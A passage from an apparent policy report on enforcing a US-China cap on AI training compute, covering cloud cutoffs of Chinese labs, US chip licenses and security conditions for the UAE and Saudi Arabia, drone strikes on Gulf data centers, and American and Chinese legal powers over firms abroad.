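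Some of the demand seems to have moved to smuggled hardware. A B300 system cost $2.8 million on the black market a week before the rule, by Downing's account, and up to $3.4 million afterwards. If both figures refer to the same kind of server, the price rose by about a fifth. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the later price at five to six times the American one. Chinese buyers also have competition, as *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Shenzhen vendor said he sells to Russians and Iranians too.

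Reports through early December mention no license granted under the rule and no Chinese retaliation, though Beijing has threatened to retaliate. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to 蔺 (2026), in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*. The commerce ministry said, "Should the US side insist on going its own way, China will take countermeasures". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) also reports the ministry's complaint that such practices depart from the consensus between the two presidents. Beijing may be waiting to see what happens when the 90 days end on February 17.

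### How fast a customer can lose access

Suppose the United States and China had a compute cap, and Washington came to believe a Chinese lab was training a forbidden model in Malaysia. An operator can lock a customer out within minutes. Most of the delay would come from deciding to cut the lab off and getting the operator to agree.

A general rule like November's reaches the most companies. The November rule took effect for new shipments three days after its release, but its 90-day grace period for existing service would be far too long in a crisis, because ByteDance's planned cluster could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 37 days. Washington could write a rule with no grace period, but that would cut off ordinary customers along with the suspected lab and leave operators no time to find out which customers were Chinese.

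A letter to one company is faster. In October 2023 the Commerce Department released new limits on chip exports to China, due to take effect in 30 days. Six days later, the US government told Nvidia that the limits applied immediately to its data center chips. But this letter concerned shipments, and a letter telling a foreign cloud company to stop a service would reopen the legal dispute about exports.

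A cloud provider can also suspend a customer without receiving an order to do so. The best-known international case involves Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned it. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services on July 30.

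The suspension was quick, but it lasted only eight days. It shows that a provider may apply the law of a government that is neither its own nor its customer's. A lab in Nayara's position could not replace 36,000 B200s as easily as an email account.

Microsoft moved more slowly against a unit of Israel's defense ministry. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Within days, the unit had reportedly moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center. Microsoft investigated, and on September 25 it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

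| Method | Example | Time to take effect | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Remote-access rule, 2026 | 3 days for new chips, 90 days for existing service | Suppliers worldwide |
| Letter to one company | Nvidia, 2023 | Immediate | One company's products |
| Suspension after sanctions | Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | 4 days | One customer |
| Suspension after a press report | Microsoft and the Israeli unit, 2025 | 7 weeks | Some services of one customer |

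Amazon cut off the American social network Parler in January 2021 with about a day's notice, faster than either of Microsoft's suspensions, and Parler was offline for five weeks. Amazon could do this because it owned and ran the servers. A Singaporean operator with a large Chinese customer has less reason to help Washington. Washington can threaten the operator's future supplies but can't log in to its machines, and Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch.

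China has no similar option against the United States, because American labs don't rent much compute from Chinese companies. It would have to retaliate in another way, such as by restricting mineral exports or access to its market, so a crisis that began with one rented cluster could quickly spread to other trade.

### What a cutoff cannot undo

If a lab has already copied its checkpoints home when it is locked out, it loses a day or two of training and the use of the chips. How much that delays the model depends on when the lockout comes and what the lab has at home.

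A run of 5 × 10^26 operations needs 165 days on 100,000 rented H100e. We assume that after the lockout the lab takes 30 days to move the run to a domestic cluster of 30,000 H100e, and that this cluster works at the same efficiency.

| Lockout on day | Share of the run complete | New finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18% | Day 510 | 345 days |
| 90 | 55% | Day 370 | 205 days |
| 150 | 91% | Day 230 | 65 days |

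The assumed domestic cluster is less than 2% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates is in China, and a government in open breakout would surely try to gather more. With 100,000 H100e of suitable chips, it would lose only the 30 days needed to move the work, however early the lockout came. That estimate is optimistic for a lab that has to adapt its program to Huawei chips. A cutoff is powerful against a small company or a country with few chips of its own. It would be less effective against China, where it would gain months, most of them only if Washington acted early, when the evidence of a breach would be weakest.

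A lockout also can't remove a finished model, what the engineers have learned or the smuggled chips already in China. If the suspicion was mistaken, the lockout would damage a lawful business and might give Beijing a reason to leave the treaty.

### Why a threat may bring the run forward

If a state plans to train a forbidden model on rented chips and expects to lose them, it has a reason to start now. Suppose the chance of a cutoff is the same each month. The state's chance of finishing is then

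**(1 − h)^(w + T)**

where h is the monthly chance of a cutoff, w is the number of months the state waits before starting, and T is the length of the run in months. A 165-day run gives a T of about 5.4.

| Monthly chance of a cutoff | Start now | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 89% |
| 5% | 76% | 56% |
| 10% | 57% | 30% |

Waiting normally has advantages, because methods improve, chips get faster, and the state may decide that it doesn't need the model. At a 1% monthly risk, those advantages could easily outweigh a six-point drop in the chance of finishing. At a 5% monthly risk, waiting lowers that chance by 20 points.

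In the bottom row, however, where the risk is 10% a month, even a run that starts immediately fails more than two times in five, so a careful planner would not depend on rented chips. A strong threat may therefore deter a breakout on foreign hardware while increasing demand for chips at home. The threat is most likely to hasten a run when the risk is moderate and the state has no other large cluster.

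The November rush by Chinese companies is only weak evidence of this effect, because they were protecting their business. The American oil embargo on Japan is a more serious example. In the summer of 1941 the United States, which had supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil, froze Japanese assets and in effect stopped selling it oil. Japan had enough oil in reserve for less than two years of war, and its naval leaders argued that delay could only weaken them. Historians disagree about how much the embargo contributed to the attack on Pearl Harbor, since Japan was already expanding by force. A lab with good checkpoints would feel less pressure than Japan's navy did, because it would keep the work it had already done.

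### Whether access is leverage worth keeping

Some American officials have argued for keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips rather than driving them away. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology. The January 2026 policy on chip sales was compatible with this idea, since it allowed some sales, though it capped a product's shipments to China at half the volume shipped to American customers. Lutnick's department also issued the November rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

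Renting compute to Chinese labs gives Washington more leverage than selling them chips. It can't take back an H200 once it is sold, but it can threaten to end a lease, though the threat works only while the lease exists. The operator's billing records also show roughly how much training a customer could have done. If Chinese labs moved the same work to domestic chips, foreign inspectors would know less about it and couldn't interrupt it.

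The counterargument is that the lab can use the compute before Washington decides whether to cut it off. Washington may never do so if it fears retaliation, and if it waits for proof, it may act after the model weights have already been moved to China. In Rhodium's permissive scenario, Chinese firms keep renting compute and narrow the gap with the United States by 2030. China's dependence on rented compute may also be temporary. An insider who spoke to Yicai Global expects China to build new computing centers with domestic servers next year, even if that is slower and less profitable, because no major internet company dares to fall behind.

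The risk of leaving a lease in place as leverage depends largely on its size. A lab renting 90,000 H100e could finish training a model of 10^26 operations before Washington had agreed on a response. With 5,000 H100e, the same run would take almost two years, which would give Washington plenty of time to notice and respond, so it could leave leases of that size in place at little risk.

Leverage also requires a believable promise to leave access alone while the other side keeps to the cap. Washington issued the November rule three days before a summit, which made such a promise harder to believe. BIS can offer access again through case-by-case licensing. A treaty could guarantee licenses for inspected clusters below an agreed size and state what evidence would justify a lockout. BIS's winter decisions on existing leases will be the first sign of whether it is willing to license any Chinese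 use.

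## American chips in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia together plan more than 11 gigawatts of AI data centers, mostly with American chips and partners. With as much computing power per gigawatt as OpenAI's Texas campus, these could hold about 9.5 million H100e, four times the middle estimate of what American companies owned abroad at the end of 2025. Only a small part of the planned capacity was running by late 2026. The US government attached security conditions to the chips, but nearly all of them are meant to prevent Chinese access, so an American company could probably train a forbidden model in Abu Dhabi without violating any of them.

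### G42's break with Chinese companies

G42 is Abu Dhabi's leading AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. G42's dealings with China worried American lawmakers, and the company cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. A few months later its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 had also sold its Chinese investments.

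Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. By then G42 had removed Huawei equipment from its operations and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this is a contract between private companies, which drafted it in consultation with both governments. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that the agreement commits both sides to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks, but did not give the terms.

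### The Abu Dhabi campus and its chip licenses

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. G42 would build the campus and run it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion. G42's partners on the cluster are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

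The partnership allows for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to TNW. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a fifth of them would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. But approvals came in smaller steps.

Microsoft received the first license of Trump's second term in September 2025. It covered GB300s equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and Microsoft already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE. An A100 has just under a third of the H100's peak 8-bit speed. If Microsoft calculated these equivalents by peak speed, the licensed and existing chips together equal about 26,000 H100e.

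In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each approval is worth 87,500 H100e if the department was counting accelerators, at 2.5 H100e each, or 175,000 H100e if it was counting GB300 modules, which contain two accelerators. The higher figure fits better with Peng Xiao's statement in January that the first deliveries would bring 200 megawatts online, since a site of that size can power about 173,000 H100e.

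The largest change came in July 2026, when a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule let exporters send advanced chips without a license to the UAE government, to G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and to eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), sets no limit on quantity, and other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's status as a major defense partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

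The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply again.

### Humain and its American partners

Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025 under its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Its partners include Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Cisco, Amazon, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, and it said in September that construction was on schedule despite the war with Iran (Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026)).

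Humain announced in November 2025 that it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Its known license, approved hours later, covers 6% of that number, or 12% if the department was counting modules. The July rule applies only to the UAE, so Humain still depends on individual licenses.

Humain announced its most definite Nvidia project in October 2026, an expansion of up to 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips. Blackwell Ultra systems would arrive in the last quarter of 2026 and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

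In August, Humain, AMD and Cisco announced that systems with AMD's MI355X accelerator were serving customers in Saudi Arabia, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Combs's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reports that Amazon also expected to open a Saudi cloud region before the end of the year.

### Planned, licensed and running capacity

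The table converts megawatts to H100e at the Texas campus's density of about 864 H100e per megawatt. Some rows overlap because Stargate UAE is part of the UAE campus and Humain's 6 gigawatts probably include its joint projects.

| Project | Planned | Licensed | Running in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW (4.3 million H100e) | No limit for approved companies | See next row |
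| Stargate UAE | 1 GW (864,000) | G42: 87,500 in 2025, no limit since July 2026 | First 200 MW expected by the end of 2026 |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Further expansion through 2029 | 26,000 through 2025, no limit since July 2026 | At least 6,800, in place by November 2025 |
| Humain, all projects | Over 6 GW (5.2 million) | 87,500 | Some AMD systems |
| Humain with xAI | 500 MW (432,000) | No separate license announced | None announced |
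| Humain's Nvidia expansion | 84 MW (at least 67,500) | Probably within Humain's license | Due to start in late 2026 |

On October 26, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still only "expected" to operate in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Very little AI compute is therefore known to be running in the Gulf, although Microsoft has probably installed some of its newer chips there by now.

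The licensed amounts also don't match the reported split of one-fifth for G42 and four-fifths for American companies. Through 2025, G42's known approval was more than three times as large as Microsoft's total. American companies may still use most of the chips, because G42 is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI and Oracle, but then the chips' owner and user would have different home states. American companies can now import as many chips as they like, so the split could change quickly.

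In Saudi Arabia, the American share depends on customers that Humain is still signing. The American customer's 50 megawatts make up 60% of the Nvidia expansion, and xAI would use the 500-megawatt site. But the first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, a new city on the Red Sea, is Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)).

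### The conditions attached to the chips

The terms for the UAE are spread over a regulation, press releases, a private contract and officials' remarks.

| Condition | Terms for the UAE | Published or reported | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | G42 and Core42 become US companies by April 6, 2027, or reapply | Published | BIS |
| Operation | American companies help to run the campus | Published in outline | Commerce Department, through chip approvals |
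| Entry to sites | US standards of physical security | Subject published, details not | Microsoft and G42 under their contract; BIS under licenses |
| Customers | Only US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, with identity checks | Published in outline | Both governments |
| Chinese equipment | G42 removes Huawei hardware | Reported | Unclear |
| Chinese users | The UAE cuts AI ties with China | Reported | Both governments |
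| | License needed to serve large Chinese customers | Published | BIS |
| Reporting | Regular reports under the November 2025 approvals | Requirement published, details not | BIS |
| Audits | Microsoft may check how G42 uses its technology | Reported | Microsoft |
| Investment | The UAE funds US data centers as large as its own | Published | None named |

The ownership condition is the most unusual, and the rule doesn't define "US company". G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American firms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TNW. Another option is to set up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) says the Wall Street Journal had reported in July only that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. A minority sale would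 change little, since Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares.

Missing the April deadline might not hurt G42 much. The commerce secretary must decide on a new application within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser, and could renew the approval. The deadline mainly gives Washington a set date to ask for more.

Few public details are available on who may enter the buildings. Microsoft had to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements before it got its 2025 license, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025). The main safeguard for G42's own chips is the Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system G42 designed. G42's release, carried by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, describes the system as approved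 under BIS guidelines.

The most ambitious form of monitoring is voluntary. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told a House committee that G42 would use cryptographic tracking and verify its end users. He said it had agreed to build a "common operating picture" that would give American policymakers "total transparency" about access to its clusters (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, 2026). By early April the State Department was more cautious, describing G42 and its partners as still "exploring" such a system in its account of a joint US-UAE meeting on March 26 (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026). Even when complete, the system would cover only G42's clusters.

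The investment condition is public but hard to check. The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE would build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In May 2026 Core42 leased 20 megawatts of data center capacity in Minneapolis (Bloomberg Government's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026)), a tenth of Stargate UAE's first phase. The UAE also agreed to invest in OpenAI's much larger Stargate sites in the United States, but an investor with a small stake in a large site could count the whole site toward the condition, or only a fraction of it.

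Much less is public about Humain. The Commerce Department said that Humain's approval, like G42's, depends on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor compliance, but it did not list the requirements.

### A forbidden run in the Gulf

Several of these clusters are large enough to train a frontier model. The next table uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates of training time.

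| Cluster | H100e | 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licensed chips through 2025 | 26,000 | 127 days | 636 days |
| G42's or Humain's 2025 license | 87,500 | 38 days | 189 days |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 173,000 | 19 days | 96 days |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 864,000 | 4 days | 19 days |

An American breakout would be easiest on chips that an American company already operates or uses. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE and BIS has approved it as a recipient, so it could train there without a new lease or license. The conditions would not prevent this, because they concern the customer's nationality and the origin of the equipment rather than the size of the model. Beijing would not see the evidence, because the reports go to BIS and the common operating picture is for American officials.

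Washington has less control over chips that G42 or Humain owns and operates, because it would need the local company's cooperation. If G42 became a US company, Washington could apply American corporate law to it, but the Abu Dhabi buildings that house its chips and many of the staff would still be under Emirati authority.

Emirati officials could stop a forbidden American run within minutes by cutting the electricity, if they knew about it. The UAE controls the campus's land and power supply, and G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, is building the campus. But G42 might not be able to see inside an American tenant's servers, and power readings don't show whether a run is forbidden.

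The United States would also lose less if a Gulf state closed a site than China would if Malaysia closed one. The first phase of Stargate UAE would equal only about 1% of the compute in the United States at the end of 2025. If the United States had openly abandoned the cap, an American company could resume its training run from a checkpoint at home within days. The Gulf chips matter more in a secret breakout, because inspectors would be watching American sites and moving the run home would expose it.

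The host could also keep the chips by sending in police, taking over the building and resetting the servers. Its engineers could not read properly encrypted data, but they could erase it and run their own programs. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, and the April 2027 deadline affects new shipments, not chips already in place. With 87,500 H100e, a host could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 38 days if its engineers could match the best American methods. Both countries have people who train language models, but their models, such as Humain's Arabic model Allam, are well behind the frontier.

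A host that seized the chips would lose future shipments, repairs and technical support, and would risk its security ties with Washington, whose forces helped defend the region in 2026. These consequences make a seizure unlikely in normal times, but they would deter the host less in a crisis in which it expected to lose its chip supply anyway.

The UAE government can get its own chips without seizing any. The July rule allows its agencies, including the armed forces, to import advanced chips without a license, and their approval has no expiry date. That approval doesn't cover state-owned companies or contractors, so an agency would have to receive the chips itself. A cap that covered only the United States and China would not limit these chips.

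### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers on March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader. Amazon confirmed on its service status page that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that another had landed near a third, in Bahrain. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026). Firefighting also caused water damage in some buildings.

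Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that one accident can't disable them all. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the strikes took two of the UAE region's three zones offline, disrupting computing, storage and databases. The Uptime Institute, a data center standards body, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. AFP's early report, *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026), described the damage across Gulf cities as collateral, but Tom's Hardware reported that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's sites.

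Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted on September 11, 194 days after the strikes, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). That is longer than the 165-day run in the earlier breakout scenario. These were general cloud sites, and a training cluster could be more fragile because its chips work in sync, so damage to the power or cooling of one hall can halt the whole run.

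Stargate UAE is also a possible target. In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the site's location, which had not been public. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed and which Iran had attacked.

Six people told Reuters that UAE officials were reviewing the campus design, and four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country. The first phase would stay where it is, with extra protection. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, rooms inside mountains. G42 said work on the campus was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision.

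Dispersing the chips would protect them but make a compute cap harder to verify. Inspectors can watch one 10-square-mile campus with satellites and a few people at the gates, but ten smaller sites, some of them underground, would need more inspectors and more cooperation from the host. Training would be only modestly less efficient if the UAE connected the sites with fast private lines, because the country is small.

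The strikes show that a government planning a breakout could also lose compute in the Gulf to military attack, a danger that export controls and contracts don't cover. Iran would not be a party to a US-Chinese cap, but it could destroy part of either side's compute for reasons unrelated to the cap. A rival that had failed to stop a forbidden run by other means might also consider an attack, although it would be attacking a third country.

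### Energy, money and Chinese suppliers

Supporters of building in the Gulf first point to energy. The Abu Dhabi campus is to use nuclear, solar and gas power, while power shortages and local opposition slow some American projects. But the full campus could use up to a quarter as much power as the whole UAE does now, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. So the country will also need to build a lot of new generating capacity.

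The Commerce Department also emphasizes that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE. This proximity helps American companies answer users quickly but makes no difference to training.

The second attraction is capital. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and its foreign trade minister said in July that it was ahead of schedule. Saudi money looks less plentiful. Humain and the Saudi state infrastructure fund, Infra, signed $667 million of financing deals in November, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain also wants to raise $2.5 billion from investors and is preparing to sell shares on the stock market. At the price implied by ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster, about $70,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would pay for about 36,000 of the 600,000 chips in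 Humain's plan. According to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026), Humain also faces difficulties in sequencing its projects and finding customers.

The strategic argument for supplying the Gulf is that Chinese companies will do it if American companies don't. The policy has had at least one clear result, since G42 removed Huawei's equipment when it wanted American chips. The threat of a Chinese replacement is weak for now, because Huawei makes far less compute than Nvidia. Supporters can answer that data centers and habits last for decades, and that Chinese production may grow.

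Critics worry most about leakage. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports their fear that G42 could rent its compute to Beijing. The rules partly address this, since G42's approval doesn't override restrictions on end use and the November remote-access rule also covers the Gulf. The remaining risk is that a customer hides its parent company, as some are suspected of doing in Southeast Asia. G42's end-user checks are meant to catch this, but there is no public evidence yet of how well they work.

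Some critics also question why Washington approved the deals. At the February hearing, Democrats noted that a firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to a line in the new rule that promises favorable review of license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. Helberg denied that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties to China. No authority has found improper conduct. The concern for a compute cap is whether an administration with such ties would enforce the conditions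 strictly.

The other objection is that each side depends on the other. American labs that move work to Abu Dhabi rely on a foreign grid within range of Iranian drones. The Emirati side relies on approvals that the US government can let lapse, and it has long worried about American access to its data. Semafor attributes G42's secure systems partly to a 2018 US law that lets American investigators demand data that American companies store abroad.

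That reliance on Washington became more visible in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job in a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Gulf deals would survive because they are based on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment also expected Nvidia to honor its contracts, but with more checks on how customers use the chips. Members of Congress used the scandal to push for including three chip-control bills in the annual defense act. The first phase of Stargate UAE may be running before Congress decides, but the campus's other 4.8 gigawatts will need chips that Washington can still withhold.

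## What Washington and Beijing can order their firms to do abroad

Washington can withhold future chips from a foreign data center, but in a breakout either government might also want control over the chips already there. It could order a company to stop serving a customer, hand over data or model weights, run a particular job, or ship the hardware home. American law is strongest on orders to stop serving a customer, because it still applies to a chip after the chip leaves the country. Chinese law gives Beijing wide authority over companies, but Chinese companies abroad mostly rent their best chips, so they can't carry out orders that require owning or operating the hardware.

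### Stop serving a customer

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US president control the export of American items and, once they are abroad, their shipment between foreign countries and transfer within them. Both Americans and foreigners have to comply. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

Many AI chips never enter the United States, since factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's accelerators and other Asian plants build them into servers. The foreign direct product rule still applies US export law to a foreign-made product if the product, or essential equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip plant depends on American tools, so the rule covers almost every modern accelerator. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that even using Huawei's Ascend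 chips could violate US export law.

In November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. But Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

Export law controls items, so using it to end a cloud service raises the legal dispute over the remote-access rule. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is a better fit because it lets the president, once he has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, block transactions in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. If the Treasury put a Chinese lab on its main sanctions list, Microsoft would have to stop serving it, both at home and through its foreign branches. Such sanctions usually don't cover subsidiaries incorporated abroad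 (the main exceptions are those on Cuba and Iran), but American managers generally could not help a subsidiary keep serving the lab.

IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", such as films and publications. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A sanctioned lab could argue that its training data and weights are exempt too, but it would already be locked out when it made that argument.

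China has started to build similar powers. Its Export Control Law of 2020 holds foreigners liable for certain violations, and in October 2025 Beijing told foreign companies to get Chinese licenses before shipping some rare-earth products between countries outside China. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* calls this the first time China's commerce ministry had used its export controls that way. A month later, Beijing suspended the measure for one year under a trade truce with Washington. In April 2026 the ministry barred exports of dual-use goods to seven European entities, including the arms maker FN Herstal, and forbade organizations and individuals outside China to pass such goods on to them.

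These powers apply to Chinese goods abroad, as the American ones apply to American technology, so they give Beijing little control over a Malaysian data center full of Nvidia chips. Beijing could tell Alibaba to drop a customer of its Singapore cloud, and Alibaba would probably comply, but this would affect few American labs.

### Hand over data or weights

In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer in a drug case. Microsoft handed over the account records it stored in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that an American warrant did not apply in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States.

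A district court sided with the government, but an appeals court reversed the decision in July 2016. The appeals court presumed that American statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and it found no such indication in the 1986 law under which the warrant was issued. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act the next month, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

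The CLOUD Act requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. If a Chinese lab stored checkpoints with an American cloud company in Johor, a US court could order the company to copy them. This power is firm but limited to legal process such as warrants, and a warrant requires probable cause of a crime. Training a model above a treaty limit is not a crime now, so Congress would have to make it one. If the lab held the only encryption key, the company could produce only scrambled files.

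Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 to let agencies compel American providers to help them collect intelligence, rather than evidence, from the communications of foreigners abroad.

Beijing's equivalent powers are broader and less clearly defined. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when police or state security bodies seek data for national security or criminal investigations. Those bodies must first go through what the law calls strict approval procedures.

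Lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend abroad. In a 2018 opinion for Huawei, the law firm Zhong Lun argued that the Chinese laws it had examined did not apply to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. The American legal scholar Donald Clarke replied that the wording matters less than whether a company could refuse the government and win in court, which he doubted. The penalties support his view that the text is not the main source of pressure. Under the Data Security Law, a company that refuses to provide data to the police faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000). That is trivial for ByteDance, which has much more to fear from losing licenses and official favor.

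The order would also be easy to carry out. ByteDance has the passwords to its own files, so its engineers in Beijing could copy weights out of Johor without asking the operator. Once the files were in China, Article 36 of the Data Security Law would help keep them there, because it forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without Beijing's approval. A treaty inspector who wanted training logs would probably need that approval written into the treaty.

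### Run a particular job

An order to train a forbidden model is the hardest one for Washington to give. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts that he considers necessary for national defense. It covers services as well as goods, so a contract for computing could qualify. But no clause in the act clearly extends it to sites abroad, and a court could apply the same presumption as in the Microsoft case. The Pentagon negotiates security-of-supply arrangements with allied governments, under which foreign suppliers can agree to give American orders priority, which suggests that it may lack the power to compel those suppliers.

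The US government could instead give the order to an American parent company. Microsoft, for example, could receive a priority contract at its headquarters in Washington state and choose to perform the work in Abu Dhabi. If a local subsidiary held the chips, Microsoft would instruct it as its shareholder. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages for contracts they break to comply, but a customer in Abu Dhabi whose job Microsoft had displaced could still sue in a local court.

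Willfully disobeying an order under the Defense Production Act carries at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, much less than the penalty for an export violation. President Biden's revoked order on AI used the act only to make companies report on their models and clusters. An order to train a model would go much further, and a company could challenge it in court, which would also make a secret breakout public. Washington would therefore do better to find a willing company and pay it.

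The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 gives China its most explicit power to take over companies' resources. After ordering mobilization, the state may requisition civilian facilities, equipment and other materials if its reserves cannot meet the need in time. Article 54 defines these as resources that organizations or individuals "own or use", a phrase broad enough to include leased chips. Everyone must accept a lawful requisition, and the state must pay compensation.

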